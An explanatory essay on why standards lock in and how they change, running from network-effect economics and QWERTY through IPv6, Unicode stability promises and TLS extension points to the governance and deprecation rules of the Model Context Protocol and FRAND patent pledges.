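Suppose ten firms use an old standard, and each gets a benefit of 1 a year for every other firm using the same standard, so each gets 9. A new standard gives any firm that adopts it an extra 3 a year. If all ten switched, each would get 12, but a firm that switched alone would get only 3.

| Firms that have already moved | The next firm gets by staying | The next firm gets by moving |
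|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 |
| 9 | 0 | 12 |

Once four firms have moved, the fifth gains 2 by following, the sixth gains 4, and the rest follow with even more to gain. The difficulty is getting the first four to move. If firms consider only the current position, a sponsor would have to pay the first three 6, 4 and 2 to cover their losses and give the fourth, which is indifferent, a token amount. That comes to a little over 12, less than the 30 a year that the ten firms together would gain, but someone has to organise the move.

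Whether the firms get stuck depends on what they know about each other. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner had firms decide in turn whether to switch. Suppose all ten firms know that the others also prefer the new standard. If nine have switched, the tenth will too, since it gets 12 by switching and nothing by staying. The ninth can foresee this, so it switches if eight have, and the same reasoning applies back to the first firm, so all ten switch. But firms can get stuck if each is unsure how keen the others are, because a firm that would happily follow others may not be keen enough to go first. Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia. Firms that all want to switch can prevent it by talking to each other, which is one use of a standards committee, but talking can make it worse when firms want different things.

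*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) models a market where users arrive over time and some already own equipment built to the old standard. It shows that when a transition has to be gradual, early adopters bear most of the disadvantage of being incompatible, while later ones join a network that already has users. A better standard can therefore fail because too few people are willing to adopt it early. Newcomers can also flock to the new standard and strand people who cannot leave the old one, since newcomers have no reason to take that loss into account. Farrell and Saloner called this excess momentum. A temporary price cut can also shut out a rival permanently, because the rival misses the early customers who would have attracted later ones.

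### How an early lead becomes permanent

These models begin with an old standard already in place. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) explains how one technology can initially get ahead. In its model, two technologies, A and B, both improve as more people adopt them. Half the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive one at a time, in an order an outside observer cannot predict, and each makes a permanent choice on arrival. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can promote it or cut its price.

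*Path Dependence*, Puffert's encyclopedia article on economic history, illustrates the model with numbers. Before anyone has adopted either technology, people who prefer A get a benefit of 10 from A and 8 from B, and the others get the reverse. Each technology becomes worth 1 more for every ten people who have adopted it. At first everyone follows their own taste, and the lead shifts back and forth at random. Sooner or later, one technology gets more than 20 adopters ahead. Then even people who would have preferred the other one get more from the leader, so every later arrival chooses it. With these numbers, A and B are equally likely to win. The outcome depends on the order in which people happened to arrive, which Arthur called "historical small events".

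The technology that wins is not always the better one. In another of Arthur's examples, all adopters are alike. Technology A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 1 for every ten adoptions, while technology B starts at 4 and gains 3 for every ten. Each adopter in turn chooses A. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if everyone had chosen it instead.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in 1995, as Puffert recounts, that an owner of B would have foreseen this. The owner could sell B below cost to the early adopters and make the money back later. In the example, an owner who started at the outset would have to offer the first adopter 6, the second 5.7, and so on down to 0.3 for the twentieth, after which people would adopt B without a subsidy. The total is 63. If the owner waited until 90 people had adopted A, the payments would start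 at 15 and continue for 50 adopters, for a total of about 380. The objection is therefore a good one when a technology has a rich sponsor early on. It is weaker for open standards, where a sponsor who pays for the early losses usually cannot collect the later profits.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), an earlier version of Arthur's paper, noted that two competing technologies can share the market if further adoption stops improving them. Arthur also warned that governments would find it hard to keep competing technologies in balance, because a small subsidy does nothing for the one that has fallen behind and a large one can drive out the leader.

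### Converters

A converter lets users of one standard deal with users of another. Suppose a firm that moves to the new standard can buy a converter that gives it a share c of the value of the old network. The first of the ten firms to move now gets 3 + 9c instead of 3. It gets 9 by staying, so moving alone pays when

3 + 9c > 9, that is, when c > 2/3.

If c is 0.7, the first mover gets 9.3 and no longer has to wait for anyone.

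But many converters work in both directions. A good one makes a transition easier to start, but harder to finish because it also helps the firms that stay behind. Without a converter, the last firm on the old standard gets nothing, and would get 12 by moving. With a two-way converter and c at 0.7, it already gets 6.3 from dealing with the nine firms that have left, so it gains only 5.7 by moving. If moving added 8 a year to its expenses, the firm would move if there were no converter, but stay if there were one.

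Converters also change who has to agree. Katz and Shapiro point out that any firm can veto compatibility when it requires a joint standard, but one firm can build a converter alone. In the 1960s, for example, Honeywell wrote a program that let its mainframes run software written for IBM's. Firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility even when society would benefit, because their smaller rivals would win some of their customers. Small firms tend to want it, sometimes even when it would leave society worse off. Strict patents can still force a firm building a converter to get the larger firm's consent.

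*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes four ways to make products work together: negotiating in a standards body, following a leader, letting everyone choose separately, and using converters or multi-homing, which means using both systems at once. Converters and multi-homing have a great advantage for people who want to replace an old standard, because neither requires anyone's vote.

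### Do bad standards really survive?

Economists have debated why widely used standards are hard to change mostly through the example of the typewriter. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) describes how Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his early machine to stop its typebars from jamming, and how the arms maker Remington bought the manufacturing rights in 1873. By the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Some rival machines had no typebars to jam, and their main row held the letters DHIATENSOR, enough to write over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

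David attributed this to touch typing. It appeared in the late 1880s, and people learned it on Remington's layout from the start. Employers wanted machines that typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that employers had. Manufacturers could rearrange the keys cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn them, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew. As evidence that this was a bad result, David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s with the keyboard August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. According to these experiments, retraining typists would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

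Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) concluded in *The Fable of the Keys* that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. Their later article for a general audience, *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), criticizes a Navy study that favored the Dvorak keyboard. After 83 hours of practice, 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%, while 18 typists who retrained on QWERTY gained 28%. But the Navy calculated the Dvorak group's gain from the first and last test scores, and the QWERTY group's from the averages of the first four and last four. Averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half. Dvorak himself was the Navy's leading expert on time and motion studies, and apparently ran the experiment.

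Earle Strong, who reported Dvorak's role, ran his own test for the General Services Administration in 1956 and found no advantage for the Dvorak keyboard. Dvorak's supporters distrust Strong as well, and Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* relays their complaint that Liebowitz and Margolis left out facts about him. The ergonomic studies are probably better evidence than either test. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, lists the three that Liebowitz and Margolis cite, which found typists 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster on Dvorak keyboards. Liebowitz and Margolis see no clear advantage in these figures. Kay replies that a product that is 5% better should beat its rival in ordinary competition, so something must have kept Dvorak from winning.

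The time needed for retraining may be one reason widely used standards are hard to change. Suppose a typist needs 83 hours of practice to switch to Dvorak, as much as the Navy's Dvorak group had, and then does typing that used to take four hours a day. A 5% gain in speed saves about 11 minutes a day, so recovering the practice time takes around 440 working days. At 6.2% it takes about 355 days, and at 2.3% over 900. An employer whose typists change jobs every couple of years would be sensible not to retrain them. A beginner has nothing to unlearn and would gain from learning Dvorak, but only if the keyboards at work could be set to it. This is the mechanism David described, but with much less at stake than the Navy figures implied.

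Puffert reaches a similar conclusion. He reports an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives, and accepts that switching would cost more than it is worth. Much of the dispute was over what counts as an inefficient outcome. Liebowitz and Margolis were looking for cases in which people failed to make a profitable switch, while David was explaining how people came to have a standard they would not choose afresh. In a later reply to such critics, David argued that one has to compare whole histories, not only their outcomes. Anyone deciding whether to replace a standard today has to answer Liebowitz and Margolis's question of whether switching would be profitable.

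A better example of costly lock-in is the small coal wagon that British railways used until the middle of the twentieth century. Collieries and others owned many of the wagons, and regulations obliged the railways to carry even antiquated ones or compensate the owners. Puffert cites research by the historian Peter Scott, who estimated that larger, modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24%. The railways did not begin the change because they would have seen little of this benefit until most of the old wagons had gone. It began only after the Second World War, when the government nationalised both the railways and the collieries and became the single owner that would collect the whole gain. The small wagons soon disappeared. Another historian, Van Vleck, had defended them as a cheap way to make small deliveries, but Scott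 found that few coal users benefited.

### From IPv4 to IPv6

The internet has no single owner, and its engineers have spent thirty years trying to replace IPv4, the protocol that used to carry nearly all its traffic. The IPv4 specification, published in September 1981, gives each connected device a 32-bit address, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. The IETF foresaw that these would run out and published the first IPv6 specification in December 1995. IPv6 addresses have 128 bits, enough for any foreseeable use. The IETF revised the specification in 1998 and made it a full Internet Standard in July 2017.

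IPv6 is not compatible with IPv4, so a device that has only an IPv6 address cannot communicate directly with one that has only an IPv4 address. Its designers expected network operators to run both protocols until nobody needed IPv4. Running both spared early adopters the loss of 9 in the ten-firm example, but it gave them very little at first, since the benefit of plentiful addresses would come later. They had to maintain two networks, they still needed an IPv4 address for each connection, and hardly any websites were available only over IPv6.

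The global pool of unassigned IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011. In June 2012, several large websites, internet providers and equipment makers permanently switched on IPv6 in a joint launch, which gave each of them some assurance that the others would move too. The share of Google's users who connect over IPv6 rose from about 1% at the start of 2013 to about 10% at the start of 2016 and about a third at the start of 2021. In late 2025, thirty years after the first specification, it was between 45% and 50%. It was above two-thirds in France and India but below a fifth in Spain, although the technical standard is the same everywhere. Most people who use IPv6 still depend on IPv4 for some of what they do online.

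Translation explains much of both the delay and the progress in moving to IPv6. Network address translation, described in 1994, lets all the devices in a home share one IPv4 address. Internet providers later put many households behind a single address. Both techniques eased the address shortage, so operators could put off the change. In 2011 the IETF standardised a way to translate between IPv6 and IPv4, which lets a phone with only an IPv6 address open a website that has only an IPv4 one. For ordinary browsing, c is close to 1, and mobile operators such as T-Mobile in the United States could move their customers without waiting for every website to follow.

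However, a website owner who stays on IPv4 alone loses hardly any visitors by doing so. The owner is in the same position as the last firm in the ten-firm example, which can keep the old standard because the converter works in both directions.

IPv4 addresses are scarce enough that companies pay for them. In 2011 Microsoft agreed to pay the bankrupt telecoms company Nortel $7.5 million for about 667,000 addresses, a little over $11 each. Since February 2024, Amazon has charged its cloud customers half a cent an hour for each public IPv4 address, or about $44 a year. That charge is trivial for a shop with one address but matters to a company with a million. Apple applied a different kind of pressure in June 2016, when it began requiring iPhone apps to work on IPv6-only networks. The IETF could not compel anyone to adopt IPv6, but app makers complied with Apple because it could keep them out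 of its store.

IPv6 is an unusually hard case because its designers broke compatibility in a system that almost everybody uses. Many new versions of standards avoid breaking compatibility, either because old equipment can still use them, as with the 2000 edition of MPEG-2 Video, or because designers reserved room for later additions.

### What carries over to AI

Some AI standards are interfaces, such as agent protocols, which specify how an AI system calls outside tools or exchanges messages with other systems. These protocols have the same indirect network effect as computers and software. Tool makers support the protocol that most AI systems use, and developers of AI systems adopt the protocol that most tools support. A standards body that arrives later with a better protocol is in the situation shown in the top row of the ten-firm table.

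Converters between such protocols should be cheap, though, because they are only software, and AI may make them cheaper still. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes AI agents that plan, write, test and revise code over many steps. If such agents can also write and maintain converters, a firm can change protocols at little cost and without waiting for others. However, Schieferdecker emphasises that this way of producing software creates a new dependence, because it matters more who controls the necessary infrastructure and knowledge as AI systems do more of the work. A firm that can easily change protocols could still find it hard to leave the company whose AI wrote its software.

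An adapter also cannot supply information that the old standard never carried. Suppose a new agent protocol requires every agent to prove whom it is acting for, and the old one has no place for such a proof. An adapter could pass on the agent's requests, so c would be high for everyday work but zero for the security check. Users of the old protocol could then carry on almost as before, and they would face much less pressure to adopt the new safeguard than if the two protocols were fully incompatible.

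ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and what it records. A company can follow it even if other companies follow something else. Switching to another standard is hard mostly because the company has already paid for staff training, internal documents, audits and a certificate. There is also some network effect, of the kind Katz and Shapiro found in car repairs, because a common standard has more auditors and consultants. Customers are also more likely to recognise a common certificate.

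Suppose that each of the ten firms gets only 0.2 a year, instead of 1, for every other firm on the same management standard. Each firm then gets 1.8 a year from the old standard. A firm that moves alone to a new standard worth 3 a year gains 1.2 a year. If retraining and a new audit cost it 2 once, it recovers this in 20 months, whatever the others do. With the interface standard, a firm that moves alone loses 6 a year until others join it. Management standards may well lock firms in less, therefore, although a company with a large compliance department could pay much more than 2 to switch.

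Certificates also let the people who run a scheme retire an old version of a standard, which nobody can do with IPv4. ISO and IEC published a new edition of ISO/IEC 27001, their information security standard, in October 2022. Certified organisations had until 31 October 2025 to move to it, after which certificates for the previous edition lapsed. But this helps only those who control the scheme. A rival body with a better standard would have to persuade auditors and customers to recognise a new certificate, which would be even harder if a law named the old one.

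Standards for testing the safety of AI models are somewhere between easy and hard to change. A developer can adopt a new test without anyone else's agreement, but its results will no longer be comparable with its own earlier ones or with those of developers who kept the old test. Running both tests on the same few models would show roughly how the scores relate. This takes far less work than running two internet protocols for thirty years, and the developer has to do it only once for each change of test.

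## Stability promises, version rules and extension points

Standards bodies can promise never to change certain features of a standard, which limits their successors' options, or they can reserve places for later additions, which is supposed to leave their successors freer. The Unicode character standard relies heavily on promises, the most important of which has held since 1996. Internet protocols rely more on reserved places, many of which failed when someone finally tried to use them.

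### A standard that may only grow

Unicode gives each character a number, its code point, so that text typed on one computer is readable on another. The Unicode Consortium, an alliance mostly of software companies, keeps it synchronized with an international standard, ISO/IEC 10646. The Consortium acknowledges that versions 1.0 and 1.1 had compatibility breaks because of the merger with that standard. In 1996, version 2.0 moved the Korean syllables to new code points, so any program that followed the new version would garble existing Korean text. The committees accepted this because hardly anyone had stored Korean text in Unicode yet, and they resolved never to make such a change again.

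The Consortium drafted written policies in 2000. By 2006, the Unicode Consortium's *Stability Policy for the Unicode Standard* included these promises:

| What later versions may not do | Applies from version |
|---|---|
| Remove a character or move it to another code point | 2.0 |
| Change a character's name | 2.0 |
| Make a valid identifier, such as a variable name in a program, invalid | 3.0 |
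| Change the normalized form of existing text | 3.1 |
| Change or remove a formal alias | 5.0 |

Normalization converts different representations of the same character to one form. For example, a computer can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and normalization lets a search for one find the other. If the results changed between versions, a database indexed under the old version could no longer find some of its own entries. UnicodeFYI's *Politique de stabilité Unicode* dates the promise to keep the results stable from version 4.1, not 3.1. The 2006 edition already acknowledged that, before 4.1, a program occasionally had to normalize text twice.

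The Consortium can still add characters, discourage the use of old ones, and correct many of a character's properties as long as the character remains recognisably the same. Its draft from 2000 explains that experts may not know exactly how a minority script's characters behave when they first encode it. The Consortium therefore bound itself mainly on points that later knowledge was unlikely to affect, such as which number stands for the letter A.

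Normalization sorts the marks attached to a letter by a number called the combining class. The Unicode Consortium may never change the class of an existing character, even though it assigned some classes incorrectly. The classes it gave to Hebrew vowel signs can put two vowels under the same consonant in the wrong order, which happens in the biblical spelling of Jerusalem. Editors of such texts have to insert an invisible character between the two vowels to keep them in order.

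A more famous mistake has done almost no harm. In 2005, Unicode 4.1 introduced the character U+FE18, a bracket for vertical text, as PRESENTATION FORM FOR VERTICAL RIGHT WHITE LENTICULAR BRAKCET. Programs can look characters up by name, so correcting the spelling would break any program that used the published name. The Consortium kept the name and added a formal alias with "BRACKET" spelt correctly. It is not allowed to change the alias either, so a typing error there would also have been permanent.

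### Could the Consortium repeal its promises?

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode® Technical Stability Policies* require the Unicode Technical Committee to keep the character standard within these limits. No outside authority stops the Consortium from changing the limits, but its own rules make that difficult. According to McGowan's *A Summary of Unicode Consortium Procedures, Policies, Stability, and Public Access* (2004), the committee then needed two-thirds of its qualified voting members to adopt or overturn a policy. Under the Consortium's *Unicode® Technical Group Procedures* (2024), repealing a policy requires the unanimous agreement of a coordinating group of the chief executive, the chief technical officer and the chairs of the technical committees. An ordinary technical decision needs only more yes votes than no votes.

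Adopting a stability policy now requires unanimity, as repealing one does. Older policies were adopted when two-thirds was enough, so they are now harder to repeal than they were to adopt. This entrenches them, even if nobody intended it. However, the board of directors appoints the committee chairs for one year at a time and can replace them sooner, so a board determined to repeal a policy could probably find chairs who agreed. The procedures can also change, and the Unicode Consortium's *Announcing Updated Technical Group Procedures at Unicode* (2024) mentions that the previous revision was only two years old.

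The disruption that a change would cause protects the most important promises better than any vote. If the Consortium moved the letter A to a different code point, software makers would surely ignore the new version, since adopting it would garble nearly every existing document. The ISO/IEC committee responsible for the parallel standard has the same policy, as McGowan noted, so the two standards would also diverge unless both bodies agreed to the move. The written policy matters more for details such as character names, where a future committee might think one small correction would do no harm.

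The Consortium has also reworded a promise. Each character has a property that marks it as part of left-to-right text, such as English, or right-to-left text, such as Arabic. In its 2006 policy, the Consortium promised not to subdivide this property's values further. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Stability Policies Updated* (2012) announced a clarification that allowed new values for a narrow class of new characters. Nine months later, version 6.3 added four characters with four new values. This resembles the convenient reinterpretation that Schelling expected from people who want to back down, but it is easy to defend because no existing character changed category. Programmers who had assumed that the list of values was complete still had to rewrite their code.

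### Why unused extension points stop working

An extension point is a part of a specification reserved for later additions, which older implementations can ignore. IPv4's designers reserved an eighth of all addresses in 1981 without saying what they were for. The IETF later assigned half of them to multicast, which sends the same data to many receivers. Nobody has managed to use the other half, about 268 million addresses, because much of the world's equipment treats them as invalid. At the price per address that Microsoft paid Nortel, they would be worth about $3 billion.

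*Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021), which the Internet Architecture Board published as RFC 9170, explains why this happens so often. Programmers who implement a new protocol concentrate on what it needs on the first day. A mistake in the code for handling unknown values does no harm until such a value arrives, which may take ten years, and by then the faulty code is running on machines that nobody maintains. Careful design doesn't prevent this. Thomson and Pauly argue that people have to use an extension point regularly to keep it available.

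TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, had a sensible rule for introducing new versions. The browser sent the highest version it supported, and the server replied with the highest version they both supported. A server that supported only version 1.2 should have answered "1.2" to a browser that offered 1.3, but many servers dropped the connection instead, and so did some firewalls and other equipment that inspected traffic along the way.

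Even a low failure rate can stop a change like this. Suppose a new version fails on one website in a hundred. Someone who visits 50 sites a week would run into a broken one about every two weeks, find that it worked in another browser, and blame the browser that had adopted the new version. Thomson and Pauly report that faulty servers and equipment caused "a non-trivial proportion" of TLS sessions to fail. TCP Fast Open, a way to start connections more quickly, failed on very few network paths, but it depended on working nearly everywhere, so those failures were enough to prevent its deployment.

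The IETF therefore stopped using the version field to negotiate versions. In TLS 1.3, published in August 2018, the browser puts the number for version 1.2 in that field and lists the versions it actually supports in an extension, a part of the message where servers generally accepted entries they didn't recognise. The opening exchange also imitates an older one so that network equipment lets it through. Careless programming had frozen the version field as effectively as a stability policy would have, though no committee had promised to keep it fixed.

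Google's David Benjamin designed GREASE, which the IETF published in 2020, to keep the remaining extension points from becoming unusable in the same way. It reserves a set of values that will never be given a meaning. A browser picks one at random and includes it among the options it offers, and a correct server ignores it. A faulty server fails while its programmers are still working on it, rather than years later when a real extension appears. The choice is random because programmers could otherwise write code that ignores one particular reserved value and still rejects every other value it doesn't recognize.

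GREASE has revealed faults in TLS implementations, but Thomson and Pauly caution that its effectiveness elsewhere is unproven. It tests only whether a server tolerates unknown values, and it cannot protect the old TLS method of negotiating versions, in which the browser sends a single number rather than a list. Someone also has to accept the failures it causes. A browser with a large market share can, because website owners will fix their servers to keep its users, but a small newcomer may look broken.

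Regular use can keep an extension point working without any special mechanism, as it does in email. Every message depends on header fields for delivery, and people keep inventing new ones, so mail programs constantly encounter unfamiliar headers and have to ignore them. Repairing an extension point that has already failed is much harder. Many servers in the domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into addresses, mishandled an extension mechanism called EDNS. Other software worked around them by switching EDNS off, which removed any pressure to fix the faulty servers. In 2018 the operators and software makers agreed to remove the workaround on 1 February 2019. The change took enormous coordination and left a small number of servers unreachable for most users.

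### Replacing an algorithm without replacing the protocol

Encryption algorithms get weaker as computers become faster and mathematicians find new attacks. Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace an algorithm without replacing the protocol that uses it. In TLS, each algorithm has a number, the browser sends a list of the numbers it supports, and the server picks one. A later committee can therefore reverse the original designers' choices by telling people to stop offering an old algorithm and assigning a number to a new one.

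TLS 1.3 was designed to accept new algorithms for agreeing on a secret key. Browsers and servers added one right after August 2024, when NIST, the US standards agency, published ML-KEM, which should withstand attack by quantum computers. An ML-KEM public key of the usual size takes up 1,184 bytes, whereas the older method needs 32, so the browser's opening message no longer fitted into one network packet. Some servers, which had never had to handle such a large key, could not read a message that arrived in two pieces, although the rules had always allowed it.

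Agility also adds to the work of testing. If a protocol lets users choose independently between four methods each for exchanging keys, signing and encrypting, there are 64 combinations to check for mistakes. And a right to add new algorithms does little good unless somebody also removes the old ones, because an old algorithm can remain dangerous for as long as anyone accepts it. In 2015, researchers published the Logjam attack, in which somebody between a browser and a server tricks them into using the deliberately weak keys that US export rules required in the 1990s. Server operators had left those options switched on to support old software.

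In response, TLS 1.3 kept agility but cut the choice of encryption suites to five. WireGuard, a program for private networks, offers no choice. If somebody breaks one of its algorithms, every user has to install a new version. That is simpler and arguably safer when one organisation controls both ends of the connection, but it would not work for the web, where nobody can make millions of server owners upgrade together. In the terms used earlier for binding a successor, agility reduces D, the damage from being stuck with a choice that later knowledge shows to be wrong. But it also makes the protocol more complicated from the first day, whether or not the choice ever proves wrong.

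### The Model Context Protocol breaks with its past

AI agents now depend on protocols of their own. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to give AI systems a standard way to use outside tools, for example to search a company's database. Developers mostly build on it with software libraries. The project reported over 97 million monthly downloads of its official libraries in December 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and close to half a billion in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

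MCP's maintainers nevertheless broke compatibility that month. In the original design, the AI application and the tool's server opened a session, and every later request had to carry the session's number. That suited two programs on the same computer. A contributor quoted in TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI* said the early design had drawn heavily on a protocol that is really only relevant on a local machine. A company running a tool on hundreds of servers had to send each user back to the server that had opened the session, or share session records among all the servers. The version of 28 July 2026 removed the opening exchange and the session, so each request now contains everything a server needs to answer it.

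MCP's change is likely to go faster than the move to IPv6, which has taken thirty years. It doesn't need every network between the two ends to cooperate, and the four main official libraries supported the new version on the day of its release. Some of the companies that wanted the change also run a large share of the servers, so they get much of the benefit. Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates* says that Google led the effort because sessions had obstructed its cloud services. Other companies had less say but still had to adapt, and PPC Land (2026) reported that advertising technology firms had to rebuild their servers.

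The Model Context Protocol (MCP) identifies each version by a date, which changes only when the maintainers make an incompatible change. Under the project's version rules, every request now includes the version it uses, not just those at the start of a session. A server that doesn't support that version replies with a list of those it does, and the application can try again with one of them. Either side may support several versions. Servers therefore check versions constantly, which should help keep the mechanism working. The reply listing other versions will be used less if nearly everyone uses the same version.

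### A year's notice

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had removed features before without much warning. They added batching, which combined several requests into one message, in March 2025 and removed it in June. When they announced the July version, they wrote of its breaking changes, "We don't intend for that to be the norm" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They backed this with a policy for deprecating features, which means announcing that people should stop using them while they still work. MCP's maintainers deprecate features so that they can remove them later, whereas Unicode never removes the characters it deprecates.

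Under the Model Context Protocol project's policy, a feature is active, deprecated or removed. Anyone proposing to deprecate a feature must explain why and, if users need a replacement, describe how to move to it. The feature then stays in the specification for at least twelve months after the release of the first version that marks it as deprecated. After that, the Core Maintainers may remove it without another formal proposal or keep it indefinitely. They can shorten the notice period to ninety days if the feature creates an active security risk that can't be fixed in place. They can also restore a deprecated feature through the same procedure used to deprecate it.

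The maintainers chose twelve months as a compromise. One of the project's design principles was that removing anything from the specification is nearly impossible, while large companies complained that supporting old versions forever was "corrosive tech debt". The agent field was also changing so fast that the maintainers did not want to promise more.

In practice the notice can be longer than the twelve-month minimum. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) announced in November that new versions would normally appear on the last Tuesday of March and September. The July version deprecated three features, including one that let a tool's server request help from the user's AI model. Twelve months will not have passed by the release of 30 March 2027, so the maintainers can remove these features on 28 September 2027 at the earliest, after fourteen months.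 If they deprecate a feature in the March 2027 release and keep to both rules, it will survive until September 2028, because the March 2028 release falls on the 28th, two days short of a full year.

The new schedule also stops the maintainers from accepting new features in the last two and a half months before a release. In the final month they allow only critical security fixes and corrections of serious defects, and each change needs a full vote of the Core Maintainers. A proposal that misses the deadline waits for the next version.

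Some developers may never see the deprecation warning. The official libraries must mark deprecated features, but they need not support old versions for any set period. Someone who rarely updates a library could go straight from a version in which a feature works normally to one in which it no longer exists. Developers who don't use the libraries have to read the documentation to learn that a feature is deprecated.

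New capabilities can now begin as extensions. Each extension has its own maintainers and version number, and both sides must agree to use it. MCP's maintainers moved Tasks, a feature for long-running work, from the core into an extension after learning from experience that it needed a redesign. They can revise it again without changing the core. Several extensions are already in use, so MCP's extension point is at least being exercised, as Thomson and Pauly recommend.

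### Who can change MCP now

In December 2025 Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund that Anthropic had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block within the Linux Foundation. The foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, but the existing maintainers continued to make the technical decisions. Under MCP's governance rules as of early December 2026, a group of Core Maintainers votes on proposals, and either of two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision. The Lead Maintainers also appoint and remove the Core Maintainers.

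Maintainers hold their seats as individuals, with no fixed term, so they keep them if they change employer. According to *Le protocole MCP (Model Context Protocol), norme open source régissant les interactions*, the two Lead Maintainers are David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, who both work at Anthropic. Anthropic no longer owns the project and has no reserved seat, but two of its employees can block any change to the specification. At ISO, stopping a revision takes eight countries out of thirty.

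Only the Lead Maintainers can propose a change to these governance rules. At least six of the eight Core Maintainers, who include the Lead Maintainers, must approve it by a two-thirds vote, and so must LF Projects, a Linux Foundation company. This gives an outsider a veto over changes to the governance rules but not over changes to the protocol. The twelve-month notice therefore depends mostly on the people who promised it. To avoid giving that notice, they would have to amend the policy publicly and would lose some trust among developers, but they would not need anything close to the unanimity that Unicode requires.

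The specification has an open licence, so anyone who dislikes the maintainers' decisions may copy it and publish a rival version. They would then have to persuade both toolmakers and AI companies to switch to it, so this right is probably useful mainly as a threat.

### Other protocols for agents

Agent2Agent (A2A) is for agents that delegate work to each other, possibly in different companies. Google announced it in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June. Its steering committee began with seats for eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. A company can replace its representative on the committee, whereas at MCP its influence depends on one person staying in the job. MCP's maintainers have stepped back from drafting in this area. *I Mapped Every MCP Working Group, Interest Group, And Extension* (Lane, 2026) reports that they turned their Agents Working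 Group into an interest group on 16 October 2026. Interest groups discuss problems but leave the solutions to working groups.

Older standards bodies have begun with narrower questions. In 2025 the IETF set up a working group on how automated programs can prove their identity to websites. Individuals have also submitted drafts on communication between agents, but such drafts have no official standing and expire after six months unless renewed. In early 2026 NIST started an initiative that relies on industry to write agent standards. Neither body can make MCP's maintainers adopt its work. However, a later IETF standard for proving identity could fit into MCP as an extension or as part of its login rules, which already use IETF specifications.

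Safeguards are awkward to add as extensions because older software can ignore them, which is convenient for a new feature but defeats the purpose of a security check. A2A lets an agent mark an extension as required, so that software that doesn't support the extension cannot use the agent. MCP's maintainers are introducing one login check in two steps. When a login service states its identity, applications must now verify it, so that an attacker cannot trick them into mistaking one service for another. In a future version, the maintainers expect applications to refuse any reply that omits the identity.

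## Patent promises that bind later owners and later committees

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol can amend their promise of a year's notice, because nobody else has a legal right to it. But when a company promises to license its patented invention to everyone who follows a standard, those users gain a right that the company cannot cancel alone. The promise can therefore still hold after the company has sold the patent or closed down, and after the committee that relied on it has disbanded.

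### How a promise comes about

A patent is essential to a standard if nobody can practically follow the standard without using the invention. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws*, engineers who help draft a standard must tell IEEE if they personally know that their employer may hold such a patent, though nobody has to search for one. IEEE then asks the owner for a letter of assurance. The owner can promise never to enforce the patent against people who follow the standard, or promise to license it to all of them, either free or at a reasonable rate and without unfair discrimination. Lawyers call the licensing promise FRAND, for "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory", or RAND. The owner can also refuse, and its engineers may keep taking part. If the committee adopts the technology, manufacturers build it into their products.

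A patent owner can charge much more once manufacturers have designed their products around a standard that uses the patent. If an equally good rival technology would cost a manufacturer 5 cents a device, the owner cannot expect much more than 5 cents before the committee votes. After the manufacturer has designed its products around the standard, replacing the technology might cost $2 a device, and the owner could ask for almost that much. Lawyers call this hold-up. IEEE's definition of a reasonable rate excludes any value a patent gains from being in the standard, so the rate in this example should stay near 5 cents. A reasonable rate also depends on how many other patents the product needs. IEEE (2019) gives the example of 100 equally valuable patents, where a 2% royalty for each would total twice the price of the product. Owners may name a maximum price in advance, which avoids much of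 this argument.

### Who can enforce it

Most users of a standard have never signed anything with the patent owner. IEEE SA's *IEEE-SA Patent Policy* (2017) describes a letter of assurance as a contract between the owner and IEEE that is intended to benefit the companies that implement the standard. In many countries, the intended beneficiaries of a contract can sue to enforce it themselves. They may need to, because IEEE enforces letters only when it chooses to and does not judge whether a royalty is reasonable.

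In 2010, Motorola asked Microsoft for 2.25% of the price of each Xbox console, or $4.50 on a $200 console, for the use of Wi-Fi patents that Motorola had promised IEEE to license on reasonable terms. Microsoft sued over that promise. A judge set the rate at about 3.5 cents per console, and a jury awarded Microsoft $14.5 million because Motorola had broken its promises to IEEE and another standards body. An appeals court upheld the award in 2015.

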